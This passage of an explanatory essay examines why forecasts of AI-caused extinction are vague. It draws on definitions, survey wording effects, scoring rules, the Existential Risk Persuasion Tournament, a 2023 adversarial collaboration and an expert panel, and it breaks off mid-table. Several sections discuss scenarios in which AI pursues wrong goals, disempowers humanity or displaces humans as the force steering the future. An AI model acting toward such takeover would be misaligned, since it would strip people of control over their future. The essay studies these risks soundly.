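# Why forecasts of AI and existential risk are vague, and whether probability decompositions and prediction markets can sharpen them

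## What makes a forecast of AI catastrophe vague

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a probability that artificial intelligence will kill most or all of humanity, or take away humanity's control over its future. AI researchers, company heads and experienced forecasters publish these numbers, known online as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". They range from well under 1% to above 70%. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some arises because people are answering different questions, or have no firm number in mind and give one because somebody asked.

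Decomposition and prediction markets might make these forecasts less vague. Decomposition splits a probability that is hard to estimate into parts that look easier, usually a chain of steps. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. How much either method can help depends on why the forecast is vague.

### A probability for something that happens once

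Anyone can check a weather service's 30% forecasts by counting how often it rained on the days with that forecast, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. Philosophers call this the "problem of the single case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates it with a coin tossed exactly once. If probability is just frequency, that coin's probability of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair.

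People who forecast AI catastrophe therefore usually mean a degree of belief. The classic way to measure one is by betting. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price, in dollars, at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% probability would consider 10 cents a fair price for this bet. This ignores, for now, the problem that a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect.

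The rules of probability only require each person's forecasts to be consistent with one another. Someone who gave extinction by 2100 a higher chance than extinction by 2200 would break them. But two people with the same evidence can follow the rules and still put the chance of extinction at 1% and 50%.

A published number can be vague in four ways, which are easy to confuse. The outcome may be undefined, the forecaster may be unsure of their own number, forecasters may disagree with each other, or there may be no result that could show any of them to be wrong.

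### Undefined outcomes

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting a 10% to 25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization. This conveys his worry clearly, but it is vague as a forecast because two historians in 2100 could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether such a catastrophe had happened.

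Forecasters address this vagueness with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves yes or no. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A casual reader of the news might well have counted this as a yes, but the institute counted it as a no because the models had already been released.

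With AI catastrophe the trouble starts at the word "catastrophe", which covers at least four outcomes:

- **Extinction.** Everyone dies, or nearly everyone. A 2022 forecasting tournament set the line at a population below 5,000.
- **Permanent collapse.** People survive, but civilization falls and never recovers. "Existential catastrophe" normally covers both this and extinction.
- **Permanent loss of control.** People survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer steer their own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions: humans lose meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of ever getting it back.
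- **Global catastrophe.** More than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be the worst event in recorded history, and humanity could still recover from it.

Even specialists define these terms differently. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining the term and finds that a definition limited to extinction leaves out cases that would be about as bad. For "global catastrophe", *Extinction of the human species* (2025) records one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and another that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today.

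Two people can expect the same outcomes from AI and still give very different values for p(doom), because they define "doom" differently. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay against the term, imagined a conversation in which Alice puts her p(doom) at 90% and Bob puts his at 5%. Both think AI is very likely to disempower humanity and rather unlikely to kill everyone, but only Alice counts disempowerment as doom. They end the conversation believing that they disagree about AI.

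The probability of an "AI disaster" depends heavily on which outcome the phrase refers to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median for AI causing a global catastrophe by the same date was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on the forecast's end date. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later study by his team in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).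 The study brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The worried group put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, their probabilities were 40% and 30%. Because both the time span and the list of outcomes grew, nobody can say how much of the convergence is due to the date. But people who seem to disagree about whether AI will cause a disaster may largely disagree about when it will do so.

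### Unsure forecasters, and forecasters who disagree

Even when the outcome and the date are fixed, a person may be unable to choose between 3% and 15%. The betting definition of probability assumes that everyone has a single fair price for every bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption can fail, because someone may be willing to buy a bet only below one price and sell it only above a higher one, and unwilling to do either in between.

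*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, found that forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey, run in late 2023, randomly assigned different wordings to its 2,778 respondents. Some named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task. Others gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, though both asked about the same event. When the survey asked about all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116.

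The answers to the extinction questions were also odd. Asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5%. Another 661 gave a median of 10% for a narrower version, in which the cause had to be human inability to control AI systems. Every case that fits the narrow version also fits the broad one, so the narrow version cannot be more probable. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%, the same as the first group, which had no time limit. People with settled estimates would not, as a group, answer like this. Many of them seem to have made up a round figure on the spot, though this is a guess.

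Disagreement between people is a separate matter, since two forecasters can each be quite sure of their number and still be far apart, but it is hard to isolate in practice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 5% question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, the question had an extra qualifying word, the answers were given in bands, and two years had passed. Any of these might explain part of the tenfold difference. Repeating the exact wording, as Kauk (2026) did with 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, is a partial fix. It makes the answers comparable but leaves "severe disempowerment" just as vague.

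### Missing feedback

In most fields, forecasters learn how good they are from their mistakes. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. A commuter who says on twenty mornings that the train has a 30% chance of being late is well calibrated if it is late on about six of them. Calibration alone takes little skill, since the commuter can say 30% every day without any idea which mornings the train will be late.

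Scoring rules ask for more. They grade each probability once the outcome is known, and reward a forecaster who goes high on the right days and low on the others. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Take a forecast of 70% for rain tomorrow. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some studies add up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

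The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70%, and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%.

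The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare events differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

When the disaster does not happen, which is the usual case, neither rule separates the two forecasters by much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher, each would have to answer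 on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. These totals are so large partly because one forecaster may draw easier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, the Brier figure drops to something like a hundred thousand, which is still more than any human forecaster has answered.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that forecasters' track records can even mislead. If a worldwide disaster has a 2% chance each year, then in every year without one, people who say 2% will look slightly worse than people who say 0%, and the average wait for a disaster is 50 years.

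Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends them partly by arguing that numbers make people accountable, because one can track who keeps being right about AI progress. Such tracking works for AI progress because results arrive every few months. But we cannot yet tell from anyone's record whether being good at predicting next year's models also makes them good at predicting extinction.

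### Base rates, chains of steps and what decomposition can do

Without feedback, forecasters rely on method, usually starting with a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If 40 of the last 100 restaurants in a town lasted five years, 40% is a sensible first guess for a new one, and a forecaster can then adjust it for the cook's reputation. But the base rate depends on which events count as the same kind. In Sempere's example, a startup founder could look at all startups, all new businesses or only the ones that friends have founded, and get a different figure each time. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty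 lies.

The other common method is to break the event into steps. This relies on *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened, which forecasters write as P(B given A). The chain rule then gives the probability of both:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 40%, and the train is late on half of all rainy days and a tenth of dry ones. The chance that it rains *and* the train is late is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Using the train's overall rate of lateness, 26%, would give about 10%, half the correct answer, because it ignores that the train is late more often when it rains. In longer chains, the probability of each step is likewise conditional on all the steps before it.

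Decomposition helps most when the outcome is undefined, because it is hard to assign a probability to a step without defining it. It can also help an unsure forecaster if the steps are closer to things they know about. When two forecasters disagree, it can show where they disagree; they may find that they agree on four steps and differ widely on the fifth. This will not necessarily bring their final estimates closer, and small differences multiply. If one forecaster's probability is twice the other's at each of four steps, their final estimates differ by a factor of sixteen. Decomposition improves feedback only if some of the steps will be resolved within a few years.

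### Reading a price as a probability

In a prediction market, people can buy and sell the philosophers' bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains on Saturday and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 40% values the contract at 40 cents and expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain 10 cents by selling it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price settles where the two balance. This is why people tend to read a price of 30 cents as the market's estimate of a 30% chance.

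A prediction market's price is only a rough measure of probability, even when the question is about Saturday's weather. Traders pay fees, and a dollar matters more to some of them than to others, so those who can afford to bet heavily have more influence on the price. When the payout is years away, traders also give up the return their money could have earned elsewhere.

A prediction market requires a clearer definition of the outcome than a decomposition does, because whoever has to pay needs a rule for when payment is due. But the people who write the contract may choose an event that is easy to verify over the one that everyone is worried about. A market also summarizes disagreement in a single price, although the traders continue to disagree. Someone who is unsure can consult that price, which reflects what the people who traded know. Traders get feedback when the contract pays out, which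 happens by Sunday for a contract on Saturday's rain but never for one on human extinction.

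## Superforecasters and AI-risk experts in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute organized it with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments, which asked about things such as foreign election results and the price of gold. Most of those questions resolved within about a year. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, or studied existential risk in general.

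Until then, few estimates of extinction risk were available. The best known were in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gave his personal estimates of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and about one in six for one from any cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers. Their team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

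### How the tournament worked

Each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, to discuss their forecasts and revise them. Next the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth and last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also wrote out their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

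All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, which covered several dates up to 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions about topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

Paying people for accuracy works badly when the answer won't be known until 2100. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed also grading forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say. The XPT rewarded this skill on questions about outcomes after 2030 and gave prizes for good written arguments.

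### What the two groups said

The experts' and superforecasters' final forecasts on AI were far apart. The table gives the medians for 2100. "Extinction" again means a population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
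| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, and the nuclear war figures come from a smaller group of nuclear specialists. The totals cover all the experts.

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is much larger for nearer dates. Hadshar gives 1.1% for the experts and 0.03% for the superforecasters by 2050, and 0.02% and 0.0001% by 2030, a factor of 200.

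Karger counts the agreement on asteroids among his favorite results. If experts simply exaggerated every danger, they should have exaggerated that one too. Both groups could start from a base rate, since scientists have estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed the same pattern in the questions on natural pandemics and global warming. Both groups used past data where there was plenty of it and ended up fairly close together, but they disagreed more about things that had never happened before.

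They also roughly agreed about how capable AI would become. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed more about what such systems would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%.

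The doubters in the teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to look for them. The worried participants replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases and weapons nobody has invented yet, and would have to succeed only once.

Tournament participants gave a single probability for extinction caused by AI, so the results do not show at which step the groups disagreed. A later survey removed one step by having participants assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive in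 time therefore explain part of the superforecasters' optimism, but the experts' figure was still six times as high. The comparison includes only about 23 experts, and the survey did not define extinction as carefully as the tournament had.

The superforecasters also gave a higher risk of extinction when asked for the total than their forecasts for separate causes would suggest. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, roughly half their median of 1% for extinction from any cause. This may not be a mistake, because they could have had other causes in mind, and the medians of several parts need not add up to the median of the whole.

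The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and AI second in their final answers.

### Forecasters behind the median

The median of 0.38% doesn't show how widely the superforecasters disagreed. Among the 88 who answered, the highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts gave forecasts between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple gave far lower ones.

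The confidence intervals published by the Forecasting Research Institute show none of this. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were surprised at how narrow the intervals were. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the interval was only twice the bottom. But the interval describes how precisely the tournament measured the *median* superforecaster's view. It can be narrow even if individual superforecasters disagree widely and each is very unsure.

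Forecasts within a group also depend on who counts as a good forecaster. The 20% of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that 20% was only five people. Superforecasters did better at this task overall because they were better at predicting one another, which may only mean that they know each other well.

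With forecasts this far apart, the headline depends on how one averages them. Take five invented forecasts of extinction: 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 4% and 30%. The median is the middle one, 1%. The mean is their sum divided by five, about 7%. A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability *p* into odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

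odds = p / (1 − p)

average odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

For these five people it gives 0.28%. So the same group believes that the risk is 7%, 1% or 0.28%, depending on the formula. The formulas also react to different people:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1% | 7% | 0.28% |
| Lowest forecast drops to one in a billion | 1% | 7% | 0.07% |
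| Highest forecast rises to 90% | 1% | 19% | 0.52% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest forecasts. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on how small the lowest forecast is, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

Someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem should use the mean as their own probability. The median is safer if the extreme answers are mostly carelessness. The Forecasting Research Institute used medians, and there is some evidence in their favor. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual on the near-term XPT questions that have since resolved. But those questions were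 about the next few years, so this result does not show that the median is the best summary of answers about 2100 that differ by a factor of billions.

### Percentages and odds

An experiment on the general public suggests that many people don't mean anything definite by their answers, which makes the extreme ones matter more. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in tens of millions, about six orders of magnitude lower.

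The new version changed the format and added the examples, so it is hard to say which caused the difference. One commenter on the announcement blamed the format, arguing that 0.1% sounds like a low risk of extinction while "one in a thousand" sounds like a high one. Another suspected the examples and suggested a test to separate the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after reading about rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and another would answer in odds after reading about common ones, such as a die landing on five.

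An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's own participants would not have shifted as much, since most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter who had blamed the format agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that an effect well short of six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand, their AI figure of 0.38% would become about one in 260,000.

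The lower answer of one in tens of millions is around a thousand times less than the risk that both groups of forecasters gave to asteroids and other non-human causes alone. Percentages seem to push people's estimates up, while odds, at least with those examples, seem to push them much too far down. Most research on how to ask for forecasts uses questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

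### Recruitment and effort

About half of the experts (51%) dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter thought this had affected the results. Superforecasters already see forecasting as something they do in their spare time, but it is an unusual way for an academic to spend a summer, so the experts who signed up and stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Both points suggest that the experts' 3% may be higher than a broader group of AI researchers would have given in the same tournament.

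Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had the opposite complaint, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly, over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype as before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who believed nobody knew how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. They probably had other objections too, which the two never discussed.

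Other participants described similar experiences in the comments on the announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. The dozen other people on the team were mostly anonymous. Another participant said they had learned a lot from arguments in the past but could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

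Alexander doubts that any of this explains the whole gap. Reasonable people who are out of their depth should also do badly on easy questions, and these participants did not. He also gives little weight to the objection that nobody collects a prize if humanity dies out, because most of the prize money was for other things. He takes the tournament's timing more seriously, since it ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. From the summer of 2022 to the summer of 2023, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe on the site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15%. But when the institute asked a few XPT participants again in May 2023, most of them kept their old numbers. Alexander himself had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% because of the tournament.

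*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a later paper by the organizers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that nobody changed their forecasts because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. It suggests they did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The organizers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

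The first of these observations is weak evidence, because someone who honestly expected AI to look harmless for years and then become very dangerous would make the same forecasts. The overestimate is harder to explain innocently. It looks like the mistake of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong about AI.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

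In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project with one question, which should have done better than the XPT if the XPT's trouble was too little time and too many questions. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For the study, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. The concerned participants were referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

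For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is broader than the XPT's. The organizers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

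The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of news from outside the project, namely that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants in such projects often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in one. About a third reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said that it was complicated. Those scholars could usually test their disagreement with a joint experiment, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

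Rosenberg and colleagues think the two sides understood each other, and call their evidence for this moderate. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, much more than people spend on an online survey. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

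However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned participants' position omitted the first point in those participants' own summary: "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". The skeptics may have described most of the argument correctly but missed the part that convinces the people who hold it.

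### Agreement about the distant future

The groups mostly expected similar things from the next few years, or at least did not differ in ways that mattered to their forecasts for 2100. Learning the answer to the best near-term question they found would, on average, narrow the gap between those forecasts by only about one percentage point by 2030.

The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

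They disagreed about how long it would take for such AI to run the world. Both groups forecast the year, if any, by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics thus expected centuries to pass between AI outthinking people at almost everything and AI displacing them. Some skeptics argued that an AI also needs physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The institute's summary lists this long gap as something that still needs explaining. A forecast of 2450 is probably best read as "not for a very long time", especially as many participants said they had no confident view of such distant events.

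This difference in timing helps explain why the two groups nearly agreed about a wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals or, for most of these outcomes, by misuse of AI. The concerned group's figure was only double its 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but the skeptics' figure was 250 times theirs. The skeptics spread the danger fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

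"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading label. Several members of the group thought their own numbers were alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies than to a 25% chance. But someone who expects the danger in 300 years may feel less urgency and may hope that later generations will know better what to do. Besides timing, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

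### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues thought these disagreements reflected two different views of how the world works. The skeptics tended to assume that things change slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. For example, many large mammals died out as humans spread across the continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future, and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first.

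In the earlier XPT, participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This pattern hinted that the disagreement went beyond AI, perhaps to how fragile participants thought the world was in general.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether the skeptics were right to distrust long arguments. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came mostly from the positions rather than the people. No one has ever built AGI, and no technology has ever killed everybody. A skeptic can simply cite that record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain how the break would happen, which takes an argument with several steps.

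A third commenter accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group's case, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Many philosophical arguments have plausible premises and delight their inventors but convince few of their colleagues. The commenter argued that if an argument cannot persuade a group with good forecasting records to assign a probability of even 1% or 2%, that is strong evidence that it is flawed. The commenter also suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

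This is a serious objection, but it relies heavily on the superforecasters' records, which they earned on questions about the next year or two. On the XPT questions that have resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost the same accuracy in both groups, and no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks. These results do not support giving the superforecasters extra weight on the long-run questions. The suspected bias is also hard to quantify. It might justify halving the concerned group's 20%, but only a very large bias would justify lowering it to 0.12%.

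Distrust of long arguments can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who doubts each step will go lower. If *avoiding* a catastrophe requires five things to go right, again at 80% each, the chance of avoiding it is about 33% and the chance of catastrophe is about 67%. Someone who doubts each of these steps will put the chance of catastrophe higher.

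The concerned group described its own view in the second way, in the point that the skeptics' summary omitted. The skeptics can answer that humanity has survived everything so far, so survival is the sensible default. The concerned group replies that base rates are harder to use for an unprecedented event, and both groups recognized this argument as an important part of the concerned group's case.

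Nobody knows yet whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't, and the institute lists this as a subject for further research. Most of the near-term questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030. By then it should be clear which group better predicted the state of AI that year, though the organizers leave open how much that should count in judging the forecasts for 2100.

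## An expert panel that ties AI risk to the speed of AI progress

People may disagree about the danger of AI because they disagree about how capable it will become, and how soon. The Forecasting Research Institute can investigate this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and surveys every month. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely an AI catastrophe would be if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, and how likely if it were rapid.

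### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 come from the AI industry and 68 are economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute wanted the kind of experts governments would consult, so it invited highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

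Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert takes 44 minutes to complete it, and the median superforecaster takes 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years and repeat some questions annually, which will show whether the same people change their minds.

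The panel is much larger than the XPT's group of about 30 AI specialists, but its members still chose to join. Only about one in fourteen of the people on the institute's recruitment lists took part. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism and 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 14% and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had invited, which barely changed the results. Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as willingness to spend 44 minutes a month on forecasts about AI.

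### Uncertainty and disagreement

When the answer is a quantity, panelists give three figures: a middle estimate, a low one they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For example, when asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the experts gave median answers of 18% for the middle estimate, 9% for the low and 28% for the high.

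Murphy and colleagues use the three figures to fit a curve for each person, showing how likely that person finds every possible value. They then average the curves. The variance of the average curve, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

Suppose one forecaster expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecaster's variance is 10² = 100. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20%, which adds another 10² = 100. So half of the total variance comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them.

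Among the real experts, each person's own uncertainty explains 49% of the variation across the questions of this kind in the first three surveys, and disagreement between them explains 51%. In forecasts of work hours, the share due to disagreement rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. These figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, because panelists did not give probabilities for the most extreme values.

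The even split may not hold for catastrophe. When someone answers "5%" to a yes-or-no question, readers can't tell whether that person would have found 2% or 10% just as reasonable.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The institute's scenarios describe what AI will be *able* to do by the end of 2030, even if few people use it that way. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary. Some of the examples that Murphy and colleagues gave the panel are:

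| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Handles half of those that take a person about 8 hours | Handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
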